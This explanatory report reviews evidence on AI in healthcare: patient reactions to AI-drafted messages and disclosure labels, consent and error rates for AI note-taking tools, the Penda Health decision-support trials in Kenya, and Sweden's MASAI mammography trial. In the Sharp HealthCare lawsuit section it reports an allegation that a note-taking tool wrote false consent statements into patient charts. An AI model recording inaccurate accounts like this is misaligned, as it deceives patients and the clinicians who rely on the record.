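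Participants read exchanges about a prescription refill, a medication side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either doctors or a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written the reply, which was labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written or left unlabelled. The researchers varied the label independently of the real author, so some labels were false. They could therefore separate the effect of the text from the effect of who participants believed had written it.

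People preferred the AI's text by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. The gap was 0.43 points when they rated how cared for they felt. An AI label reduced satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. The share of satisfied ratings was 78% for messages labelled as AI, 82% for those labelled as human and 81% for those without a label.

The label's effect did not differ measurably between AI and human text, so it can be added to the effect of who wrote the text. An AI reply labelled as AI should score about 0.17 points higher than a human reply labelled as human. On these figures, a clinic that switched to AI drafts and told patients so would still have slightly more satisfied patients than before. Satisfaction with the labels did not vary significantly with the seriousness of the topic, although the study may have been too small to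 detect a difference.

These results are three years old. Current models write better, and patients have had more experience with AI, so both effects may have changed. The participants judged invented exchanges, came from a single health system, and were older and better educated than the committee members who didn't respond.

Satisfaction doesn't measure safety either. A parent could be very satisfied with a kind, detailed reply that wrongly attributed the symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis to a virus. Participants in the study never saw a dangerous reply, because doctors had checked the AI's replies for accuracy beforehand.

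### The wording patients preferred

In a follow-up survey, 893 participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI use. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." It was also the shortest, and the researchers said Duke was adopting it.

The wording is easy to understand but never mentions AI, and a patient could take "automated tools" to mean a spellchecker. If AI wrote the whole message and Dr. T. only approved it, "written by Dr. T." is hardly accurate. California's AB 3030 requires an unreviewed message to carry a disclaimer that generative AI generated it, and this sentence probably wouldn't satisfy that requirement. California requires no label on a reviewed message, so a clinic there could use this one voluntarily.

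Patients' preferences are therefore a poor guide to how much a label should reveal. Patients may like this wording because it emphasizes the doctor's role. An alternative like "AI drafted this message and Dr. T. checked it" would be as short and more informative, though this study does not show how patients would rate it.

### Reasons to tell patients anyway

Cavalier and colleagues recommend disclosing the use of AI even though doing so slightly lowers patient satisfaction. They argue that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including where a message came from. Clinicians already know far more than patients do, and hiding the use of AI would widen that gap. On this view, clinics owe patients disclosure as a matter of respect, and would still owe it if the effect on satisfaction were larger.

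Patients also can't reliably tell who wrote a reply. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which 392 people correctly identified whether a human or a chatbot had written a medical reply about 65% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Participants in the Duke study rated unlabelled messages much like those labelled as human, perhaps because they assumed that a person had written them. If so, clinics that don't disclose their use of AI leave many patients wrongly believing that a person wrote the reply.

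Cavalier and colleagues discuss an argument by the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who doubts that a bare notice of AI use means much to patients. A fuller explanation of the technology and its risks could overwhelm people who trust their clinician to choose well. One compromise is to let each patient decide whether to be told, which Cavalier and colleagues consider ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice.

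Disclosure is harder to justify as a safety measure because its effect depends on what patients do with the information. A label might prompt the parent to write back that the child is also unusually thirsty, but it might go unread if it appears on every message. The double label in the April 2024 draft of AB 3030 could reassure people too much, since "reviewed by a human" sounds safer than the simulation suggests it is.

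Even so, the double label would probably have been better than the exemption. Patients would have known the truth, with what seems to be a small drop in satisfaction, and clinicians would still have reviewed the messages. The exemption also removes the instructions for reaching a person, which a parent whose child is getting worse may need more than the label. California could restore those instructions for reviewed messages without settling the argument about labels.

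Researchers could test the effect on safety directly by showing parents the reply about stomach viruses with no label, an AI label or the double label, and counting how many would phone the clinic.

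## AI note-taking in consultations and therapy sessions

A doctor who approves an AI-drafted note took part in the conversation it describes, so they should find errors more easily than in an AI-drafted reply to a patient. But a note-taking tool needs a recording of what the patient said in private, which makes consent more important.

### From recording to signature

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes how AI note-taking works in Abridge, a tool that more than 150 US health systems have adopted.

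| Step | What happens | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A phone or laptop records the visit | The patient's consent, before recording starts |
| Transcript | Speech recognition turns the audio into text | The clinician can read the transcript but not change it |
| Draft | AI turns the transcript into a structured note, also drawing on the patient's earlier records | Software looks for statements that the transcript doesn't support |
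| Review | The clinician edits the draft | Human oversight |
| Signature | The note enters the patient's record | The clinician takes responsibility for it |
| Afterwards | The patient can read the note | The patient can ask for a correction |

In the company's own tests, the speech recognition captured 97% of medical terms, so it would miss about two in a conversation with 60. The software that checks the draft caught 97% of unsupported statements. But it compares the draft with the transcript, so it is unlikely to catch the name of a medicine that the speech recognition transcribed incorrectly.

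Clinicians can highlight any part of the draft to see the matching passage of the transcript. This is a good way to catch an invented symptom. It doesn't help with a symptom that the draft left out, because there is nothing to highlight.

### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

In late November 2025 Jose Saucedo, a patient of the San Diego health system Sharp HealthCare, filed a proposed class action over a visit that July. De Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, sets out what he alleges:

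- a Sharp clinic recorded his appointment with Abridge without telling him or asking him;
- he found out only when he read his medical notes;
- Abridge automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented", when they had not;
- the audio went to the company's servers, where its employees could review it;
- Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients in this way.

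De Marco's December 2025 report mentions no court finding on any of these points, so they are allegations. Saucedo also alleges in the complaint that the clinic apologised and acknowledged the recording. Sharp told reporters that it could not comment on pending litigation.

California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. According to ArcaMax, Saucedo's suit against Sharp HealthCare cites damages of $5,000 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 patients, the total would be $500 million. Becker's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that Saucedo also wants Sharp to amend his medical records.

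The alleged consent statements are the part of the case that matters most for human oversight. If the allegation is true, doctors signed notes describing conversations about recording that never took place, an error they needed no medical knowledge to notice. A hospital that checked for consent by searching its notes for the word "consented" would also have found near-perfect compliance. A safer design would keep the proof of consent out of the AI's draft, for example by having the patient sign a form or agree aloud at the start of the recording.

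Saucedo's account also shows that patients can find errors by reading the record. They can easily spot some, such as a medicine they have never taken, but may not recognise a mistake in a technical description of an examination. They also need evidence if the clinic disagrees. Saucedo says Sharp told him that the file could stay on the company's servers for about a month before deletion. Quick deletion protects privacy but destroys the best evidence of what people said. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* reports a separate legal dispute that began when a patient tried to obtain the recording of a telehealth visit.

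Other patients have made similar claims. A proposed class action from April 2026 accuses Sutter Health and MemorialCare of using Abridge without consent, according to TechTarget. Another suit alleges that Dayton Children's Hospital let Abridge take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products, as Van Alstin reports in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. All these suits involve Abridge, possibly because so many hospitals use it.

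### What patients agree to

Patients are much less willing to accept recording when they are told more about it. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who had experience of AI note-taking tools. After a brief description, 84 of them (81.6%) consented. When the description also covered the AI's features, data storage and the role of companies, 57 (55.3%) did.

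Of the 103 patients, 99 considered it important to their decision to know where the audio was sent, and 101 to know who had access to it. A short description therefore gets more agreement partly because it leaves out information patients say they need in order to decide.

The survey is limited because patients responded to scenarios and most were university graduates. The longer description combined several topics, so the result doesn't show which one put people off. The survey also doesn't show how patients would react to figures on errors in the notes.

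Far fewer patients refuse in practice. Lawrence and colleagues cite a refusal rate below 0.5% at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, where patients learned of the tool from signs or a spoken explanation. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% declined in a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. These figures could mean that patients who trust their doctor don't mind the recording, but the Kaiser Permanente rate would also count any patient who didn't read the sign as not refusing.

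Clinicians can lower the refusal rate further by choosing whom to ask. Lawrence and colleagues studied 18 clinicians, some of whom used a "gut feeling" to identify patients who wouldn't like the tool. Physicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* also avoided mentioning it in some visits. If they also left it switched off, they protected those patients but kept likely refusals out of the statistics.

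Patients can also find it awkward to refuse AI note-taking, because the clinician usually asks them aloud at the start of the visit. One physician told Lawrence and colleagues, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Another said that explaining the tool to get consent was a waste of time when every second counts. Many clinicians were unsure how the company stored the data, so they could not have properly answered patients' questions about it.

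Lawrence and colleagues suggest telling patients about AI note-taking before the visit, asking again in the room, and giving them a clear way to opt out. Advance notice would give patients time to think without a doctor waiting for an answer. The suggestion of partial consent is also useful, since a patient might accept recording for a blood pressure check but not for a conversation about depression. Refusal is practical only if the clinician can still take notes by hand and has time to do so.

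Few patients seem to want to give a single consent for all future visits, though it would save time. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, surveyed patients at a UK fracture clinic. Of the 54 who answered, 24 wanted clinicians to ask every time they used the tool, 12 wanted consent at every visit, 6 were happy to agree once, and 12 preferred no AI at all. However, 13 said they would rather not be told about it, so no single procedure would suit everyone. The sample is small, and patients at a fracture clinic disclose less sensitive information than therapy clients do.

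### How often the notes are wrong

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used a note-taking tool for 7,545 notes in summer 2024 and checked 356 of the drafts for errors. Omissions were the most common problem, and one draft left out a patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication. Errors in other drafts included an invented diagnosis of diabetes, an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, and a spouse's anxiety medicine listed as the patient's own.

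Ontario's government tested 20 AI note-taking tools before approving them for purchase by health care providers. Each company received the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that all 20 tools made errors. A study by Asgari and colleagues, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, counted errors by the sentence.

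| Source | Invention | Omission | Wrong detail or speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues: 356 notes from real visits | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes | 9.3% of notes |
| Auditor General of Ontario: 20 tools, two recordings | 9 tools | 17 tools missed mental health details | 12 tools recorded the wrong drug |
| Asgari and colleagues: 12,999 sentences | 1.47% of sentences | 3.45% of sentences | No figure in the summary |

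These rates measure different things. If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing an invention, a 20-sentence note has about a 26% chance of containing at least one. A company could truthfully advertise the 1.47% figure, but the 26% figure is more useful to a clinician who has to sign the whole note.

The Ontario results are worse than the Davis rates would predict. If a tool invents something in 11.5% of notes, it has about a 22% chance of inventing something in at least one of two notes. At that rate, four or five of the 20 tools would be expected to do so, but nine did. The recordings may have been unusually difficult, or the outside assessors may have been stricter. Doctors who check their own notes can also overlook things, which would make the Davis figures too low.

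Ontario's test may even have been lenient. The companies produced the notes without supervision, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. Accuracy also made up only 4% of the purchasing score, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario, and a company could win approval with no points for accuracy.

Human notes also contain errors, so the fairest test compares AI and human notes of the same conversation. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes such a study by the US Veterans Health Administration. Researchers gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The clinicians scored higher in all five cases. The gap was largest in a back pain case with background noise,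 where epocrates reports average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for clinicians and 20.3 for AI. However, the clinicians worked from recordings and didn't have to examine a patient at the same time, so the notes they write at the end of a busy day may be worse.

Tools have improved since these tests. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) points out that the Ontario findings cover tools available up to summer 2025.

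### How carefully clinicians edit

Most of the Davis errors were minor, but 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) contained one that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. In a sample of 960 notes with editing data, doctors left 14.9% unchanged. If serious errors were equally common in unedited notes, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes went into patients' records with a serious error and no edits. The real number could be lower, because doctors probably edit bad drafts more often. The total number of notes with serious errors could be higher, because an edited note can still contain one.

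A careful doctor could reasonably approve many drafts without edits, since the Davis doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of those they assessed.

Editing habits also differ greatly between doctors. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one Davis physician to 69.3% for another. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), 175 of 207 clinicians edited moderately, 28 edited heavily and 4 accepted drafts almost as they were, which a hospital-wide average would not show. The pattern of editing did not differ significantly by specialty.

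When clinicians edit AI-drafted notes, they mostly change medical content. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, analysed 713 edits in 200 notes. Of these edits, 40.0% involved tests and procedures, 30.3% involved symptoms and 27.3% involved medicines. Only 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded. Since the researchers chose notes that clinicians had edited, the study can't show how many errors clinicians missed.

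Some errors would be hard for anyone but the clinician to catch, because a later reader would have no reason to doubt the note. In a separate study, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 30 clinicians described problems they had corrected. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's own. Another included a discussion of chemotherapy for a different patient, because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it.

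Clinicians seem to edit AI-generated notes less as they gain experience with the tool. Aslim and colleagues followed 1,868 physicians as their health network introduced Abridge. Compared with their first month, physicians were about 5 percentage points more likely to keep an AI-generated note after two to five months, and about 12 points more likely after six to twelve. They also accepted more of the text unchanged. Overall, they kept the note in 29% of sessions, and when they did, they left an average of 83% of its text unchanged.

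Aslim and colleagues think doctors edited less because they learned to organise their conversations so that the tool produced better drafts. The doctors did rate later notes slightly higher. But they would also edit less if they had stopped reading closely, and editing data can't distinguish between these explanations. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics that nobody who has just seen 49 perfect notes will be fully attentive to the fiftieth.

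A hospital could find out by having a second clinician compare a random sample of signed notes with their transcripts and count the remaining errors. In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, the clinician would have to do this within 30 days, before the company deletes the recordings and transcripts.

Asking every doctor to read every transcript is less realistic. Medical Economics cites a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted a tool saved 16 minutes of documentation time per eight hours of scheduled appointments. For a doctor who sees 24 patients in those eight hours, that is 40 seconds per patient, much less than it takes to read the transcript of a 20-minute conversation.

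Few systems check that anyone has read the note. Wachter's hospital has no technical way to confirm it, and Ontario didn't require doctors to attest that they had verified their notes. The Auditor General recommended that the software require this attestation. That would at least remind doctors of their duty to check the note, but they could click "confirm" as automatically as they sign.

### Therapy sessions

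In therapy, an accurate transcript can omit much of what happened. Suppose a therapist asks a client whether she has thought about ending her life. The client looks away, says nothing for ten seconds, then answers, "Not really." The transcript contains only those two words, and the AI's draft note might read "Client denies suicidal thoughts." The therapist would have recorded the hesitation and asked more questions, but a colleague who reads the note before the next session would see only a clear denial.

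Seuren, Williams and Cresswell reviewed 27 papers and reported that transcripts leave out silence and gestures, according to a summary in Medical Economics. Speech recognition also often drops sounds such as "um", which can signal uncertainty. Clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues complained that AI drafts turned their tentative statements into definite ones. A psychiatry participant called the drafted assessments "severely lacking" because psychiatric work involves inferring what patients mean from what they say.

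Risk statements need particular care because small differences in wording matter. A client may have thoughts of suicide without a plan, or a plan without the intention to carry it out, and may name a reason to stay alive. A summary that merges these details can make the client seem at much lower or higher risk than they are. The Ontario test is worrying because 17 of the 20 tools missed key details about patients' mental health in at least one recording, and some notes described anxiety that nobody had mentioned. The government's programme was intended for therapists as well as doctors.

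Doctors often describe aloud what the tool can't pick up from audio, such as the location of a rash. A therapist can't easily do this. Telling a client "you went quiet just then" may help her, but announcing for the recording that she looks close to tears probably won't. It would be safer for therapists to write the risk assessment and their observations themselves, straight after the session, and let the tool draft the rest.

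Recording may also make clients less open. In the survey by Lawrence and colleagues, 35.0% of patients said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illegal activity. At the UK fracture clinic, 16 of 54 said they would be less open, while 24 disagreed. These are predictions, and people may forget about the recorder after a few minutes. But if a client does hold back something important, checking the note against the conversation will not reveal it, because it was never said.

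Practitioners have mixed views of AI note-taking. Mental health professionals at Kaiser want more safeguards on the tool that records appointments there, according to CapRadio's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, physicians and psychologists gave AI notes similar overall ratings. Psychologists scored them lower only on succinctness, perhaps because short summaries lose personal detail, but the sample was small.

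The main studies of errors and consent provide little evidence about counselling. The 31 doctors in the Davis pilot included no psychiatrists, only 2 of the 200 notes in the editing study came from psychiatry, and Lawrence and colleagues studied clinicians in general medicine, its subspecialties and surgery. The figures from these studies may therefore be too optimistic for therapy. In a useful trial, researchers would randomly assign sessions to AI or handwritten notes, then ask clients privately whether they had held anything back.

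Until such results exist, therapists have good reason to follow the stricter professional guidance and ask for consent to each tool. Illinois already requires this consent in writing for recorded sessions. Therapists should also make it easy to pause the recording, because a client who agreed at the start can't know what will come up later.

### Social work

Social workers face some of the same problems, with more people in the room. Suppose a social worker visits a family, and a grandmother says the father hit his son. If the AI's draft note attributes this to the boy, a second-hand report is recorded as the child's own disclosure. If it attributes the remark to the social worker, it can look like a professional finding. Either error could affect where the child lives, especially if the note reaches a court.

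Homes are also harder places to record than clinics. A television, a barking dog or two people talking at once could cause the kind of problems background noise caused in the Veterans Health Administration study. That study used primary care visits, so it doesn't provide an error rate for home visits.

Consent is also harder to get, because a parent's agreement to the recording doesn't cover the grandmother or a neighbour who drops in. The parent may also feel unable to refuse someone whose report could influence whether the child stays at home. A social worker should therefore explain that refusing will not count against the family, and be ready to take notes by hand. When a child or another relative makes an allegation, the social worker should write down who said it and the words they used before reading the AI's draft.

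## AI support in routine care in Kenya and Sweden

Experiments with written cases can show how often doctors accept a wrong suggestion, but not whether real patients benefit. Two large projects followed patients in routine care while clinicians made the final decisions. In Kenya, an LLM checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes. In Sweden, AI scored mammograms (breast X-rays) for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read them.

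### From a button to a background check

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship, treat most patients there on their own. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

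Penda introduced its first LLM tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice. According to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, they used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, although use rose from 4% to 47% in that time. The researchers partly attribute the low use to overconfidence. Clinicians who feel sure of a diagnosis see little reason to ask for a second opinion, even when they are wrong.

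Clinicians who did ask for advice weren't very good at filtering it. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visit records from July to September 2024. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 of these visits (7.8%), and 67 of the harmful recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. Clinicians changed their notes in only 38% of visits overall, so some of the harmful advice may have matched what they had already written.

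Penda's own quality team had earlier checked 100 visits and found no unsafe advice (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). If the true rate of harmful advice were 7.8%, the chance of 100 visits containing none would be less than one in a thousand. The two teams therefore probably had different standards for harm, which is a reason not to rely on a clinic's audit of its own tool.

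In January 2025 Penda changed AI Consult to run in the background. When a clinician completes an important field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends what they have written so far to GPT-4o, with a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing, but they do not have to change their decision.

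Njeri describes a yellow alert about a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. The alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The software helped without having to diagnose the defect, because it led her to examine the boy again and find evidence that wasn't yet in the record.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it uncomfortable to change it. Early versions raised too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories, so Penda relaxed that threshold and kept red for more serious gaps, such as missing vital signs. It added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

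### Fewer errors, according to physicians

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of these visits. In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

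These percentages are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, and the share with a diagnostic error from about 35% to 29%. The physicians also found errors in many visits that the software had not flagged.

| Final signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |
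| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |

Errors were about twice as common after red as after green, so the colours are informative. But by the physicians' standards, a clinician who reads a green tick as approval of the treatment would be wrong in about a third of cases.

When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They also judged visits from the notes, without seeing the patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping, especially the 32% drop in history-taking errors.

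Patients reported no clear benefit. In phone calls about a week later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. The median visit took 16.4 minutes for clinicians who had the tool and 13.0 minutes for those who didn't.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seventeen of the study's 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could have affected the main results, but an independent trial was needed.

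### How Penda got clinicians to respond

At first, clinicians often ignored red alerts. Penda tracked this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last signal in any category was still red. The software also ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could count the warnings they would have seen. The rate began at 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the warnings initially made little difference.

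Penda then changed the software and the way it managed its staff. Many alerts had been arriving too late to be useful, so engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. Penda also stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics didn't offer. From March, respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, and clinical leaders presented real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient collected the medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Penda also showed each clinician with the tool their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers'.

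The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others. The tool had reduced treatment errors by 4.3% in the first month, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect, but it reduced them by 12.7% in the main period. Penda changed so many things at once that the effects of coaching and faster alerts can't be separated. Among the clinicians who left the most visits in red, the rate rose again towards the end.

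Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer initial warnings. The share of their visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall in the other group. They may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned to write notes that the software would not flag. The ratings offer weak support for the second explanation. Ratings by another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, much larger than the reduction in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM may be too generous when rating notes that clinicians wrote with an LLM checking them.

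Ranking clinicians by this rate is also in tension with their freedom to disagree, because a clinician who rightly rejects a red alert gets a worse score. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Penda could avoid penalising good judgement by letting clinicians record a reason for overriding an alert, having a second clinician check a sample of those reasons, and leaving justified overrides out of the score.

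Ignoring alerts can also be dangerous. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinician had the tool. In three of those seven, the software had given a warning that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed it. One patient was an infant with low oxygen levels, who died. The software had recommended giving oxygen, but this was in the first month, when red alerts didn't always appear, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The tool's advice did not create a new risk in any of the 12 reports.

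### Did patients do better?

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a cluster-randomised trial published in 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured how an almost identical version of the tool affected patient outcomes. They randomised 103 clinical officers rather than individual patients, because a clinician can't unlearn the tool's advice before seeing the next patient. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics.

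The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. The raw and adjusted results can differ in direction because some clinics' patients were split unevenly between the two groups. One clinic had 329 patients with AI Consult and 24 without,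 and another had 90 with and 585 without. If one clinic's patients are sicker than another's, the raw comparison is misleading.

The trial therefore didn't show a benefit to patients, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

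The family physicians also reviewed 2,000 visits in detail. The odds that they considered the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had the tool. This supports the earlier study's finding of fewer errors. But the trial found no clear improvement in several specific practices, including the use of antibiotics for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure, so the higher ratings of the notes are weak evidence that treatment improved.

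Clinicians were again reluctant to follow the warnings. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8%, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%.

| Clinician's response to the advice in a red alert | Share of 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues often followed wrong alerts, but in Penda's clinics the more common problem was that clinicians did not use good advice. The trial added no incentives to act on alerts, so it was a fair test of ordinary use but may understate what the tool could do with continued coaching.

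The trial also started only four days after the earlier study ended. If some clinicians in the control group had already used AI Consult and kept habits they learned from it, the measured benefit would be smaller than the true benefit.

The trial was more independent of OpenAI than the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, though the company had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

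### One radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which is hard to sustain when radiologists are scarce. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* how the software's score from 1 to 10 determined what happened next.

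| AI risk score | Approximate share of scans | Radiologists | Help from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 70% | One | The score |
| 8–9 | 20% | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | 10% | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |

Several rules protected the quality of the reading. Radiologists looked at each scan before turning on the marks, so they had to search the image themselves. They could see the score from the start, however, so this first look wasn't fully independent. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. They were also told to call back women in the highest 1% of scores for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. When the software failed to process a scan, which happened 342 times, it went to two readers as usual.

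The score determined how many radiologists would read a scan, and nobody checked it first, so this part of the system was not advisory. If a woman with cancer received too low a score, one radiologist read her scan instead of two. The AI could not remove that remaining reader, and this limit protected her even if nobody noticed that the score was wrong.

Women in the Swedish study received information about it in invitation letters and text messages, and could opt out at their appointment. An ethics authority had waived the requirement for written consent. Only 172 of 106,106 women (about 0.2%) opted out, but this figure doesn't show how many read the letter. In the Kenyan trial, which asked for written consent and mentioned the AI tool, 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (about 3%) declined.

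### More cancers found with fewer readings

With AI support, the number of mammogram readings fell by 44.2%, from 109,692 to 61,248, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Radiologists still found more cancers with AI support (338) than without it (262), and the rate of false alarms was almost the same.

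A better test of screening is how many cancers it misses. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates this result by saying that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12%. The trial did achieve its main aim of showing that AI-supported screening didn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

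Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers (338 of 420), compared with 73.8% (262 of 355) without it, a statistically significant difference. Both totals include the interval cancers. The AI group had 65 more cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the two groups much alike. Chance may explain some of these extra cancers. AI support probably also found some cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for more than two years, and perhaps some that would never have caused harm.

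This makes the gain in detection look larger than the fall in missed cancers. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers and screening had still missed 82, it would have detected about 77% of them. But the extra cancers don't look trivial. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the additional 76 were invasive, and that AI support didn't increase detection of the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. If AI mainly found dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in the AI group at later screening rounds, and the researchers want to study whether this happens.

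Many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, says that getting started is easy and mainly involves adding the software to existing systems. But the trial tested the software together with rules for how radiologists used it. A region that installed the software and let inexperienced radiologists read alone, or showed them the software's marks immediately, would be using a method that MASAI didn't test.

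### What the clinicians contributed

The two projects used almost opposite forms of oversight. At Penda, the clinician decided first and the AI checked the decision, so an AI error could reach a patient only if the clinician acted on it. In Sweden, the AI assessed the scans first and directed the radiologists' attention, but a radiologist still read every scan.

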